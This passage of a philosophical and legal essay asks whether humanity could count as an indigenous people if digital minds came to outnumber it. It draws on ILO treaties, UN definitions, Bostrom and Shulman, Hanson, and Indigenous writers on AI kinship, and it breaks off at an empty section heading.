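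Daes suggests thinking of indigenous peoples as native to their own ancestral territories within a state, even if the people who control the state are native to the country as a whole. A small people can then be invaded from a few miles away, because a neighbour who seizes the next valley still enters it from outside. Her argument does not show that minds made in a town's own data centre could colonise the town, because humanity claims the whole Earth, and nothing made on Earth can enter it from outside.

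Creating minds could still be a way to colonise a particular people. Suppose a government wants to keep a disputed province and starts up five million loyal digital citizens on servers there just before a referendum. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to restrict the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. The province's residents would have much the same complaint as people whose land a government has filled with settlers. But the coloniser would be a human government, and it would be wronging the people of one province rather than humanity as a whole.

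The ILO's 1989 treaty probably doesn't solve this problem for humans. It lets a people trace its descent to those who lived in a country when its present boundaries were set, but most French people could probably do that, and nobody calls the French an indigenous people for that reason. The date matters for a group such as the Sami because other people drew borders across their land, whereas humans drew all the existing borders. If a digital majority founded a state with new borders, the humans living there would meet the condition, but so would the digital minds already running there and, if copying counts as descent, their later copies.

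The treaty's other category, tribal peoples, may be more useful, because it carries the same rights without requiring a history of conquest. Daes concluded that the rights in the treaty's 1957 predecessor came from a people's history as a distinct society, not from conquest. Humans could therefore qualify even if no one had invaded them, but only if they were distinct enough from the rest of the population.

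### The old and the young

Coming later and taking over does not in itself amount to colonisation, or every generation would colonise the one before it. Young people take over the jobs, the houses and the government, and they change the language and the laws, often to their elders' dismay. Yet nobody regards the old as an indigenous people or the young as colonists. The young did not cross a border, since older people produced them. Even the babies made from garden waste that Shulman and Bostrom imagine would not be invaders, however many of them there were.

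Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Immigrants and newcomers by birth*, raise a related problem by asking whether the usual arguments for a state's right to turn away immigrants would also let it refuse membership to its own citizens' newborn children. Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants Does Not Imply the Right to Exclude Newcomers by Birth*, argues that they would not, because excluding a newborn harms the parents, who are already members. On this view, that harm is what makes the exclusion wrong, not the harm to the child. A digital mind made by a company may have no parent whom its exclusion would harm. If Carnes is right, a state could refuse membership to such a mind more easily than to a baby. That would be convenient for humans, but it would make the mind's standing depend on whether any existing member cares about it, and the same reasoning seems to make an orphan easier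 to exclude than other children.

### AI as humanity's descendants

For some writers, the comparison with children is more than an analogy. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Robot Books asked him whether machines with no trace of biology could really be descended from humans. He said they certainly would be ("from who else?"). Human minds would shape them deliberately, and he thought our thoughts represent who we are better than the unconscious chemistry of our cells. He compared the change from DNA to the change from vinyl records to CDs, which left the tune the same. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

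The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, defends a similar view on evolutionary grounds in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now building AIs to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these traits on. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection does not favour one's own generation over later ones.

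In another essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes the fear of AI as a form of "othering", or marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees that there is a tension but asks whether fearing an uncontrolled other is always the bad kind of othering. An indigenous claim need not involve fear or hostility, so this charge weakens it less than the argument about descent does.

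If Hanson is right about descent, digital minds would be heirs of the pre-digital world alongside humans, not outsiders to it. They would share human ancestry, which had seemed to be the one link with the past that only humans had.

But he uses a very loose idea of descent. People pass culture to strangers as well as to their children, and a colonised people does not become its rulers' offspring by learning their language and law. Most humans also have no part in building AI. A farmer in Bolivia would be an ancestor of a technology company's digital minds only in the sense that a childless villager is an ancestor of the neighbours' children.

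Hanson compares restricting AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day dominate those who stayed. He argues that it makes no sense to take sides against people in space before any exist, because they would be descendants like any others. But he allows that once both populations exist, it might make sense for each to promote its own side. In the case considered here, humans and digital minds both already exist.

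Children differ from digital minds in two ways that matter more than the definition of descent. Children replace their elders slowly, with fewer than two births a year for every hundred people alive, whereas a million digital minds would be about as numerous as humans after 13 months if their number doubled every month. A newborn also needs about two decades to become a voter or compete for jobs, and during that time older people teach her and get used to her.

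Children also need the same things as their elders. A 25-year-old breathes the same air as a pensioner and expects to draw a pension herself one day, so even a selfish young majority has reason to look after the old. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds need not suffer from pollution, disease or biological ageing. The members of a digital majority will not grow up to be human, so they could let the air become unbreathable without harming themselves.

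Neither difference is inevitable. Governments could slow the copying, and engineers could build minds that care about human welfare. Moravec expected something like this. He proposed that humans use their "founder's position" to make intelligent machines "tame", with supporting humans as their most basic motivation. The machines would then provide for biological humanity as dutiful children look after ageing parents. But this comparison depends on a kind of control that families don't have, because parents cannot choose a child's most basic motivation, and many people would think it wrong to try.

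Differences in speed and need may therefore give humans a claim to protection from digital minds that the old do not have against the young. But this claim would rest on vulnerability, so it would be just as strong if the digital minds had been here first.

### People brought without choosing to come

People can also come to live on someone else's land because a third party forced them to. Jodi Byrd, a Chickasaw scholar, calls such people "arrivants" in *The Transit of Empire* (2011), borrowing the word from the Caribbean poet Kamau Brathwaite. *Waves of Arrivance* (De Line and O'Shaughnessy 2018) explains that she applies it to people whom European and Anglo-American colonial violence forced into the Americas. If "Indigenous" and "settler" were the only categories, the descendants of enslaved Africans would have to count as settlers alongside the descendants of enslavers. The indentured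 labourers planters brought to Fiji and Hawaii do not fit neatly into either category.

Digital minds would resemble arrivants in that someone else decided they should be there, probably to make them work. Their makers could also use them against the earlier inhabitants. Harvey's *Unsettling Diasporas* retells Byrd's story about the archaeologist Charles Peabody, who hired Black workers around 1900 to excavate burial mounds sacred to the Choctaw and Chickasaw. The workers did the digging, but the project was Peabody's. Similarly, if a company ordered its digital workers to clear farmland for a data centre, the farmers' loss would be real, and their grievance would mainly be against the company.

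The comparison is weaker on the question of a homeland, since arrivants were taken from somewhere. De Line and O'Shaughnessy trace the word to Imogene Kennedy, a Jamaican religious leader whom two researchers interviewed in 1971, and argue that its original meaning is unrelated to Byrd's. Kennedy spoke of her family's "arrivance" from Africa. Slavers had captured her grandmother, who was later coerced into signing up for plantation work in Jamaica on the promise that she could eventually go home. Kennedy said of herself, "I belongs to Jamaica, I born here." Every digital mind, including the first, would be in Kennedy's position rather than her grandmother's, because it would have no earlier home to be sent back to.

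Digital minds would also differ from voluntary immigrants. Waldron quotes the Canadian judge Thomas Berger, who argued that immigrants chose to come to Canada and to submit to its laws and institutions, whereas indigenous peoples did not immigrate as individuals or families who expected to assimilate. On this reasoning, a country may expect immigrants to accept its laws in a way that it may not expect of indigenous peoples. Digital minds would not have chosen to come, so humans could not tell them that they had accepted human property law by coming. In this respect, they would be more like indigenous peoples than immigrants.

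Human laws could still bind these minds. In his eighteenth-century essay "Of the Original Contract", the philosopher Hume observed that hardly anyone remembers having consented to their government. If a duty to obey the law required consent, most native-born citizens would not have one. Digital minds might owe the law as much obedience as those citizens do, but citizens can usually vote to change it. Makers could try to secure consent by designing minds that agree to human rule from the start, but Bostrom and Shulman doubt that engineered consent reliably protects a mind's interests.

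### Equal status and unequal treatment

Waldron quotes one dictionary definition of the indigenous as "born or produced naturally" in a land. Bostrom and Shulman's Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination casts doubt on any attempt by humans to use the word "naturally" to exclude beings made in a data centre. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in their ontogeny, or how they came into existence. It would not matter that one grew in a womb and the other came from a factory. The principle is mainly meant to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused caste. It does not make every digital mind the equal of a human, because many may function or feel very differently.

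Bostrom and Shulman mention one view on which origins matter. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human came close to producing someone with more typical faculties. But this view would not obviously give ordinary humans a higher status than digital minds whose faculties match their own.

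The principle is about moral status, and equal status does not always require equal treatment. An indigenous claim therefore may not conflict with it, even though the claim treats people differently because of how they came to be in a place. Bostrom and Shulman give several examples of such unequal treatment. Doctors might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain from it. Parents can owe more to their own child than to a stranger's, and a promise creates a duty to the person who received it. Illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them.

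The rule about illegal copies is the closest to the human case, because it treats minds differently based on their origin without implying that they matter less. A special human right to land could be defensible in the same way if it rested on a promise, an attachment to a place or a need for security, but it would violate the principle if it rested on the idea that minds born in the ordinary way matter more.

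### What the makers owe, and what humans can complain of

We usually owe more to someone we create than to someone who arrives from elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI's developer, and anyone else who causes a particular copy to exist, must consider its welfare if it has moral status. If an AI can evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created. They should also try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. Because companies and states that make minds for profit may lack parental instincts, Bostrom and Shulman want the law to regulate this kind of reproduction. They add that society may owe compensation to some AIs, such as those it has restricted for public safety.

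Humans would find it harder to treat digital minds as intruders because humans created them. Parents cannot treat their daughter as a trespasser when she becomes expensive to raise, since they brought her into the world. Similarly, a company that created a million minds and then ran short of electricity would owe them more than a country owes to strangers who arrived uninvited.

A few companies and governments will probably have chosen to create the digital minds that displace humans. They cannot call those minds intruders, but humanity as a whole will not have made that choice. A herder in Mongolia who loses her pasture to a solar farm for digital minds will have had no say. She has a strong complaint against the builders, and could reasonably demand a share of the profits and limits on further copying. The builders have hardly any complaint, because they have already profited. Anyone making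 a claim on behalf of all humanity would be making it for both the herder and the builders.

People born later face a different objection. The arrival of digital minds would change so much about who meets whom that the humans alive fifty years later would be different people from those who would otherwise have been born. If an act wrongs only those it leaves worse off, these people could not complain about the decision that led to their existence. Shulman and Bostrom note this implication, but reply that a strict version of this view would also remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and that most people would reject it for such reasons. The view would also undermine existing indigenous claims, since hardly any Māori alive today would have been born if the British had never come. And because indigenous status belongs primarily to peoples, which outlive their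 members, a person can share in a grievance that began before she was born.

Humans would be in the best position to object before anyone built the minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that humans have a moral reason, at least from their own point of view, to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, power and potential for well-being. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a version of this argument about super-beneficiaries, whose claims would count once they existed. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer people to create only minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. Developers who ignored this advice and created a majority that wanted the land humans live on would wrong other humans. They might also wrong the minds by giving them needs they could meet only at someone else's expense.

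## Distinctiveness, self-identification and who speaks for humanity

Humans who could not show that they had been invaded might still count as a tribal people if they were distinct enough from the rest of society. Daes concluded that the ILO's 1989 treaty required almost nothing except distinctness of any group.

### Being different and choosing to be

The ILO's 1957 treaty described tribal populations as "at a less advanced stage" than their neighbours. It defined indigenous populations as the subset of tribal populations with a history of conquest or colonisation. The 1989 treaty dropped the idea of stages, and its reference to state boundaries made a history of conquest much less important. In Daes's view, two rounds of negotiation had merged the categories into "a single broad test of distinctiveness".

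She found one remaining difference between tribal and indigenous peoples. A people can be tribal without wanting to be, if the state governs it under special laws, but it is indigenous only if it chooses to keep its own institutions and identity. This difference nearly disappears because the treaty makes self-identification a fundamental criterion for both. A group therefore has to differ from its neighbours and want to stay different. Jules Deschênes, who worked on the definition of minorities for the UN, cared about the wish to stay different because he saw no need to worry about groups that did not want protection.

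Humans could probably satisfy the clause about special laws. The government of a mostly digital society would need rules that apply only to beings with human bodies, such as those on childbirth, vaccination and burial. These rules would arguably give humans a status under "special laws", even if they had not asked for them. It is harder to say what humans as a whole would be choosing to preserve.

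### What all humans share

In 1930, the Permanent Court of International Justice described a "community" as people with a race, religion, language and traditions of their own, who feel solidarity because they share them. Humanity would not be a community in this sense, because humans speak thousands of languages, follow religions that contradict one another, and live under about 200 national legal systems.

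Human variety does not settle the question, because the treaty's test is how a group compares with the rest of society, not how alike its members are. Aboriginal Australians spoke more than 250 languages when the British arrived, and all these groups are indigenous in relation to the settlers. But they are many indigenous peoples rather than one, and the same might be true of humans.

A more serious difficulty is that the digital majority might share human culture. A digital mind trained on human writing could know Finnish law and enjoy Finnish jokes. A Finn might have more in common with it than with a fisherman in Sri Lanka.

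The resemblance might not last. In one human year, a digital society running 1,000 times faster than human brains would live through 1,000 years of history. The only surviving manuscript of *Beowulf* is about that old, and English speakers today cannot read it without training. Recordings and daily contact with humans would slow cultural change, but if digital culture changed anyway, humans would become culturally distinct simply by staying as they were. They would then fit Daes's factor of voluntarily perpetuating a distinct culture quite well.

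Humans could keep this status even if their culture changed. José Bengoa, an alternate member of the Working Group on Indigenous Populations, argued that a distinct culture should not be decisive, because indigenous societies change like any others. On his view, teenagers who took up digital music would not give up their rights.

Biology separates humans from digital minds much more clearly than culture does. Daes identified four elements in the court's 1930 formula: biological distinctiveness, cultural distinctiveness, the wish to remain distinct, and social cohesion. She added that the racial element was "no longer admissible as a matter of law or science". The scientific objection is that races are poor biological categories, and it doesn't apply to the real physical difference between a human body and a computer. The legal objection is harder to answer, because rules against racial discrimination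 exist to keep a person's rights from depending on inborn physical traits. Digital minds with the same moral status as humans could appeal to the same principle.

Martínez Cobo's definition refers to a people's "ethnic identity", which ordinarily distinguishes some humans from others. He tied that identity to a people's culture, institutions and laws. Someone could argue for a wider meaning, since everyone concerned was human when he wrote, but shared biology would still not fit his description.

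Human bodies shape human institutions. Every society has customs for feeding people, raising children, treating the sick and burying the dead. According to Daes, the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a culture can consist of a way of life tied to the use of land, such as fishing or hunting. Farming and keeping rivers clean enough to drink from could also count as culture. Biology would then matter indirectly, through the ways of life that depend on it.

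A culture common to all humans would include few specific customs. Everyone mourns, but a Hindu cremation differs greatly from a Jewish burial, and parents teach their children their own group's custom. So in a digital society, the test of distinctiveness would fit the Finns or the Sami better than humanity as a whole.

### Uploads, implants and adopted machines

Nobody chooses to be born with a body, so it is odd to call human distinctness voluntary. This would change if people could have their brains scanned and run as software, a process known as uploading. Those who declined would be keeping their bodies by choice, and it would be an open question whether those who accepted still belonged to the group.

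Daes reports wide support for deciding membership by self-identification and acceptance by the group, but says it is unclear whether these are enough without an objective link such as ancestry. An uploaded woman has the same ancestors as before if she is still the same person. If she is only a copy, her ancestry is doubtful, even though she remembers her grandmother as well as the original did.

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost the legal right to live on the Tobique reserve in Canada because she married a non-Indian man. After the marriage broke up, the Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her group. It did not rule directly on whether she was still legally an Indian, but Daes thinks it implicitly treated her as still belonging to her band, which had apparently not objected to her living on the reserve. A law that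 expelled uploaded people from human communities could face a similar complaint if their neighbours wanted them to stay.

Copying makes it riskier for a people to accept a digital mind as a member. Suppose a village of 500 people accepts one uploaded woman, who then makes 600 copies of herself. Each copy remembers growing up in the village, and together they can outvote everyone else. A people that controls its own membership could admit the woman and refuse her copies, but each copy would remember being admitted.

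A human with digital parts is an easier case, as long as membership doesn't depend on a percentage. Some governments and tribes have relied on "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from members of the group. Under a similar rule for brain tissue, a stroke patient might lose her membership once an implant took over too many functions. Her family and neighbours, who knew her before and after the operation, could decide more sensibly without a number.

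The hardest case is an AI that grows up in a human family, speaks its language and keeps its customs. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay by four Indigenous writers, draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to explore whether AIs could be relatives. One of the four, the Plains Cree writer Archer Pechawis, put the question to Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge. Goulet immediately explained the forms of address. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an older sister would be *nimis*. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept an AI into his circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", adding that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He thought many Cree people would flatly refuse.

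Another of the writers, Suzanne Kite, describes the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives. It joins humans to one another, and its requirements include a feast and gifts for which a person should be ready to give away everything they own. Kite sees in it a framework for reciprocal relations with all beings, though she does not propose holding it for machines.

An AI that a Cree community accepted as a member would lack only descent. A human child adopted from another people also lacks it, and many communities count adopted children as their own. The AI could therefore belong to the community without being human. If humanity's claim to be indigenous rested on culture and acceptance, it would include this AI, while a claim resting on biology would exclude it.

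### Who could make the claim, and who could dispute it?

In Geneva, being accepted as indigenous depended on the views of other indigenous peoples as well as on self-identification. The Working Group let groups attend without proving their status and relied on indigenous organisations to point out improper claims, such as those of Afrikaners in the 1990s. Daes thought this had worked well on the whole. The anthropologist Merlan (2009), in *Indigeneity*, notes that open attendance also made the category malleable, and that people went on quietly discussing who really belonged. The United States was far stricter, with a 1978 law that required groups seeking recognition as tribes to show with scientific evidence that they met seven criteria. In 1996, more than 100 groups were still seeking recognition.

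The open approach helped peoples who did not fit the usual image of an indigenous people. In August 1989, the Maasai activist Moringe ole Parkipuny became the first African to address the Working Group. The Maasai do not claim to be Tanzania's first inhabitants, and in their own histories they arrived several hundred years ago. But Parkipuny had stayed with the Navajo and the Hopi in the United States and noticed that their problems resembled those at home, according to an essay excerpted in History News Network's *Is it Time to Rethink the Term "Indigenous"?*. He told the Working Group that African herders and hunter-gatherers faced the same problems as indigenous peoples elsewhere. Humans outnumbered by digital minds might make a similar appeal, which would be strongest if their land and customs were already under threat.

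Parkipuny was speaking about people he had grown up with, and other Maasai could contradict him. No one can speak for all humans in the same way. The UN General Assembly comes closest, but its delegates represent governments, and if digital minds became citizens, those governments would represent them too. Humans could elect an assembly of their own, though they would first have to decide whether uploaded people could vote.

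It is just as unclear who could dispute the claim. In Geneva, indigenous organisations could judge a newcomer's claim because they knew the subject and were not part of the group making it. But existing indigenous organisations all consist of humans, so they would belong to the group making the claim. The only outsiders would be digital minds, who would have to give up land or power if the claim succeeded. Existing indigenous peoples would still be the best judges available, because they know what the status is for and have something to lose if it becomes meaningless.

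Humans would easily meet another of Daes's factors, recognition by outsiders. A digital government that counted humans separately in its census would already be recognising them as distinct, though it might not grant them any rights.

Humans might not want to identify as a single people. Merlan contrasts definitions that list the properties of indigenous peoples with "relational" ones, which focus on their relations with others. Identities can change when outsiders arrive. Before Europeans came to New Zealand, for example, *māori* was a word for "ordinary". Humans have never needed a name for themselves as a people among other peoples, but they might want one if they shared cities with digital minds. Yet Merlan observes that many members of groups now classed as indigenous still think of themselves first in terms of a place, a set of people or a way of life. A woman in Lagos might likewise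 still think of herself primarily as Yoruba and Nigerian rather than as one of the humans.

Some people might refuse the label "indigenous" because accepting it could mean giving up a claim to their own state. *Are Tibetans Indigenous?* discusses research by the geographer Emily Yeh, who found that Tibetans in exile had largely rejected the label. They understood it to mean sovereignty without a separate state, which would make it harder to separate from China later. Humans who still hoped to govern the Earth could likewise object that calling themselves indigenous meant accepting a state run by digital minds.

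Others might decline to identify as indigenous because they agree with Hanson that AIs are humanity's descendants. Since membership requires self-identification, nobody could enrol them against their will. The resulting indigenous people would be smaller than the human species and might include a few adopted AIs. Its representatives could speak for many humans, but not all.

### If everyone is indigenous

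Several Asian governments have already rejected narrower claims to indigenous status by arguing that everyone in their country is indigenous, or that no one is. The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury (1998), in *“Indigenous Peoples” in International Law*, called the dispute "the Asian controversy". The concept had developed in regions dominated by the history of European settlement, and it was unclear whether it should apply in Asia.

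The Carnegie Council's *Identity, Recognition, and Group Rights* (1996), a report on a workshop where Kingsbury presented an earlier paper, summarises the objections to the concept of indigenous peoples. China argued that the concept was inseparable from European colonialism. India replied that after centuries of migration and mixing, no one could say who had come first. It added that protecting the first settlers would miss some groups that needed help and include others that didn't. It might also encourage chauvinists, since a group that is weak nationally can be very powerful in its own district.

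Kingsbury took these objections seriously and argued that any single worldwide definition would cover far too many groups or far too few. He therefore preferred to let the meaning develop through particular cases. His 1996 paper proposed some essential requirements: a group should identify itself as a distinct ethnic group, have a long connection with its region and have experienced exploitation. It listed non-dominance, attachment to a particular area, and differences of language, race or culture as relevant factors.

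Kingsbury's list includes race among the relevant factors, so biology could support a human claim. But humans would struggle to meet two of the essential requirements, because they are not an ethnic group and digital minds may never have exploited them. Joseph Chan, a political theorist at the workshop, worried that even Kingsbury's list was loose enough to blur the line between indigenous peoples and minorities. Extending it to eight billion people would make that problem much worse.

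India voted for the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007. Its delegate then quoted the ILO's definition and said that India therefore regarded its "entire population" at independence, "and its successors", as indigenous (United Nations, *108th plenary meeting*, 2007). Indonesia's delegate said that its whole population had remained unchanged since colonisation, and that the rights in the Declaration were therefore "not applicable" there. Both governments could support the Declaration without accepting that any group of their own citizens had a special claim under it. The Declaration would clearly apply in the four countries that voted against it, which were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

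India's reading has some basis, since most Indians descend from people who lived there before the British took over, and they have kept many of their own institutions. The ICCA Consortium's *Indigenous peoples* makes the same point about the Philippines, where a definition based only on descent from pre-colonial societies would include nearly everyone. In Nepal, which no foreign power colonised, that definition would include either everyone or no one. James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur, still identified the Adivasi Janajati as Nepal's indigenous peoples because of how they identified themselves, their distinct languages and customs, and their long exclusion from the dominant social and religious order.

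Indians as a whole may have been indigenous in relation to the British, but we can't infer from this how a hill people stands in relation to the government in Delhi. Daes found the unease of Asian and African governments understandable, but she answered that indigenous peoples are native to particular territories within a state. A people can be native to one valley, for example, in a way that the country's other citizens are not.

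Daes's answer protects small peoples but weakens a claim for all humanity. Humans are native to the Earth in roughly the way that Indians are native to India. As a group, they have no particular ancestral territory within it to distinguish them from a digital population made on the same planet. The Sami and the people of a fishing village do have such a territory. If a digital state took over the whole Earth, Daes's reasoning would support many separate human claims to particular places, including some by peoples who are not indigenous today.

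### The effect on existing indigenous peoples

A claim for all humanity could hurt the peoples who already have this status. A mining company that wanted Sami land could say that its shareholders were indigenous too. A government could do the same with more authority, as India and Indonesia have done within their own borders. In China, the state sorts all its citizens into 56 official nationalities that include both Han Chinese and Tibetans, and this makes it legally impossible for Tibetans in Tibet to identify as Indigenous, according to *Are Tibetans Indigenous?*

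Negotiations with digital minds would create a further danger. Suppose a council representing humanity agrees to give up some land for data centres in return for a guarantee that humans can keep their cities. Cold, thinly populated land would be attractive, and some of it is reindeer pasture. Most humans would gain from the agreement, but Sami herders would lose pasture they depend on. If humanity counted as a single indigenous people and the council could consent on its behalf, the herders would lose their own right to refuse.

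Namibia's history shows that a people who needed recognition as distinct from their rulers can later deny that recognition to smaller groups among them. Daes recalls that the League of Nations treated the whole territory of Namibia as "indigenous" when it placed it under South African rule. In 2007, Namibia's delegate told the General Assembly that his people knew what it was to be "second-class citizens in the land of our birth". He then said that indigenous peoples in Namibia were "not an entity distinct from the rest of us", and that hunting and gathering was only a passing stage in the life of any society, though he promised help for marginalised communities.

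The two kinds of claim are still logically compatible. Hunter-gatherers can have a good case against Namibia even though Namibians had a good case against South Africa. Similarly, the Māori could join other New Zealanders in a claim against a digital majority while continuing to press the New Zealand government for the return of land. For this to work, humanity's claim would have to apply only against digital minds and the states they control, and no human government could use it as a defence against another human group. Each indigenous people would also have to keep its right to consent to projects on its land.

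Making humanity's claim under another name would be safer still. Kingsbury's *“Indigenous Peoples” as an International Legal Concept* (1995) points out that much of the international law bearing on indigenous claims does not depend directly on the category of "indigenous peoples". Humans might be able to defend their homes, livelihoods and cultures without using the word "indigenous", leaving it to the peoples who fought for it.

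### What Indigenous writers say about AI

Some Indigenous writers would object to the human claim for a different reason. Lewis and colleagues believe that humans are neither the height nor the centre of creation, a view they say is central to many Indigenous ways of knowing. They criticise the idea that AI policy should put human flourishing first, and want people to treat AIs with respect and reciprocity, as part of a wider "circle of relationships", rather than as tools or slaves. They recall what it is like "to be declared non-human by scientist and preacher alike", which gives them reason to distrust a politics that divides humans from everyone else.

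They stress that they do not speak for their communities. Pechawis reports that when he suggested at a dinner party in 2018 that AIs might be kin, his guests, who were mostly Native and came from several nations, largely opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI had already developed as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis thinks this worry is reasonable. He fears that governments and corporations will use powerful AIs to carry out policies based on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, not that a rogue AI will destroy humanity.

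In *Relation-Oriented AI*, Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023) describe two workshops in Hawaii in 2019, where 35 people, most of them from Indigenous communities across North America and the Pacific, discussed the same question. They insist that there is no single Indigenous perspective on AI. Their guidelines let each community decide, through its own customary rules, whether and how an AI enters its circle. One theme of the workshops was AI as a *skabe*, or helper, in a relationship where humans and AI care for each other and neither is the other's master.

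Kiki King rejects this approach in *AI is Anti-Indigenous* (2026), written for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an Indigenous organisation in California. She argues that AI is neither intelligent nor conscious, and that the term "AI" hides the work of badly paid people who label data. The claim that AI is not intelligent is hard to reconcile with what AI systems can now do, and whether any of them is conscious remains disputed. But her main argument is that AI, under its present owners, is a tool of colonialism that companies use to extract water, minerals and data. She urges readers to stop using generative AI.

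King comes closer than the other writers to saying that people in general are being colonised. She argues that "AI colonialism" has spread beyond Indigenous people and is swallowing the whole working class. Her claim doesn't cover all of humanity, because the colonisers in her account are also human. She also doesn't suggest that everyone threatened by AI becomes indigenous. She wants other people to learn from Indigenous leadership how to resist colonialism while living under it.

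King and Pechawis agree that AI is dangerous in the hands of companies and governments, but disagree about whether a machine could ever be a relative. Their disagreement matters for any claim made in humanity's name. If a Cree community adopted an AI as a younger brother, a human council might insist that the AI was one of the newcomers, with no right to live on land reserved for humans. The council would then be overruling an Indigenous people's decision about its own members, a power Martínez Cobo thought no state should have.

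## Non-dominance: numbers, power and past subjugation

Martínez Cobo's definition requires indigenous peoples to "form at present non-dominant sectors of society". Humans do not meet this requirement, since they run every government on Earth and no society yet has non-human citizens that would make humans only one sector of it. If indigenous peoples must be non-dominant, humans cannot be indigenous until they lose power. The people who worked on the concept at the UN disagreed about whether non-dominance is required.

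### Must an indigenous people lack power?

Daes rejected a literal reading of "at present", which would make the status temporary. On that reading, a people would stop being indigenous once it won a fair share of power. It would then lose the rights that had helped it, and might lose the power again. Daes took non-dominance to imply some discrimination or marginalisation, which justifies international action. But she denied that a group stops being indigenous if measures to realise its rights succeed and it is no longer non-dominant.

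The Inuit of Greenland are a good test of her view. They make up nearly nine-tenths of Greenland's 57,000 people and control its parliament, and in the Self-Government Act of 2009 Denmark recognised the Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination. Hardly anyone thinks the Inuit stopped being indigenous that year. A literal reader of Martínez Cobo could reply that they are still non-dominant in the Kingdom of Denmark, where they elect two of the 179 members of parliament and the Danish government controls defence. But if Greenland became independent, this reply would fail, and the Inuit would be indigenous on Daes's view but not on the literal one.

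Daes was defending groups that gain power through their rights. Her argument doesn't obviously help humanity, which has held power all along. By her reasoning, humans who lost power to digital minds could still count as indigenous after recovering some of it, but this wouldn't extend to humans who had never lost power.

José Bengoa went further than Daes. He regarded non-dominance as "an empirical reality but not necessarily a substantive feature" of indigenous peoples. Similarly, most nurses are women, but being a woman is not part of being a nurse. If Bengoa was right, humans could claim to be indigenous even today, despite their power. He also argued that a distinct culture should not be decisive, but he gave weight to being the first people and to strong ties to the land, which humanity as a whole would find hard to show.

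The law gives Bengoa some support. The ILO's 1989 treaty has no condition about power, and its 1957 predecessor did not require evidence of oppression. A Sami Council representative told the Working Group that Martínez Cobo's criteria were adequate, but the ones he called cardinal were historical continuity, self-identification and group membership. Daes also pointed to the UN General Assembly's 1960 test for colonies. Under that test, a territory counts as non-self-governing on the face of it if it is geographically separate and ethnically or culturally distinct from the country governing it. Evidence of subordination can strengthen the case but isn't necessary. She thought it illogical to use oppression to distinguish indigenous peoples from victims of classic colonialism.

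Yet without any condition about power, it is hard to explain why the Sami are an indigenous people and the Danes are not. Daes herself could find only one difference between indigenous peoples and peoples in general: the groups usually called indigenous had been unable to take part in building a modern state. This makes powerlessness a criterion again, but in the past rather than the present. Humans don't meet this criterion, because they built every existing state. They might meet it only if digital minds one day founded a state and gave the humans living there no part in designing it.

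African practice also takes power into account. JURIST's *UN report urges Botswana government to combat marginalization of indigenous peoples* (2025) reports that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights does not count Botswana's majority ethnic group among the country's "indigenous peoples", although most of the group's members are native to the country. So even though the treaty does not require a people to lack power, a group that governs its country should expect others to resist its claim to be indigenous.

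### Fewer people or less power

Humans who did not qualify as an indigenous people might try to claim the weaker rights of a minority. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language, but it does not guarantee them land or self-government. Daes insisted on a strict distinction between minority rights and indigenous rights, although she admitted that most indigenous groups could meet the usual tests for a minority.

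The best-known tests come from Francesco Capotorti, an Italian jurist who studied minority rights for the same UN Sub-Commission as Martínez Cobo. He required a minority to be "numerically inferior to the rest of the population of a State" and "in a non-dominant position". Daes explains that, together, these tests require a group to lack both political power and the numbers ever to win it democratically.

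Asbjørn Eide, who worked on the subject for the Sub-Commission in the early 1990s, started from Capotorti's definition but dropped non-dominance because he thought size and distinctiveness were enough. Fernand de Varennes, as UN Special Rapporteur on minority issues, also dropped it. In a study for the United Nations (2019), he argued that controversy over who counts as a minority was weakening minority rights. Under his test, which Scoop (2019) describes as objective, a group is a minority if it makes up less than half of the population. De Varennes (2020), in *Education, language and the human rights of minorities*, again offered a working definition to guide the UN's activities. Nagy and Vizi (2024), in *Conceptualisation and operationalisation of minorities in international law*, find that still no definition has won universal acceptance, and warn that this makes it easier to abuse minority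 rights.

Sociologists often define a minority more by its lack of power than by its numbers. LibreTexts' *Minority Groups*, a teaching text, treats minority status as mainly a matter of political power and cites Black South Africans under apartheid as a subordinate group that formed a majority. Eight billion humans controlled by a few thousand digital minds could be a minority in this sense, but not under de Varennes's test.

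### How soon digital minds could outnumber humans

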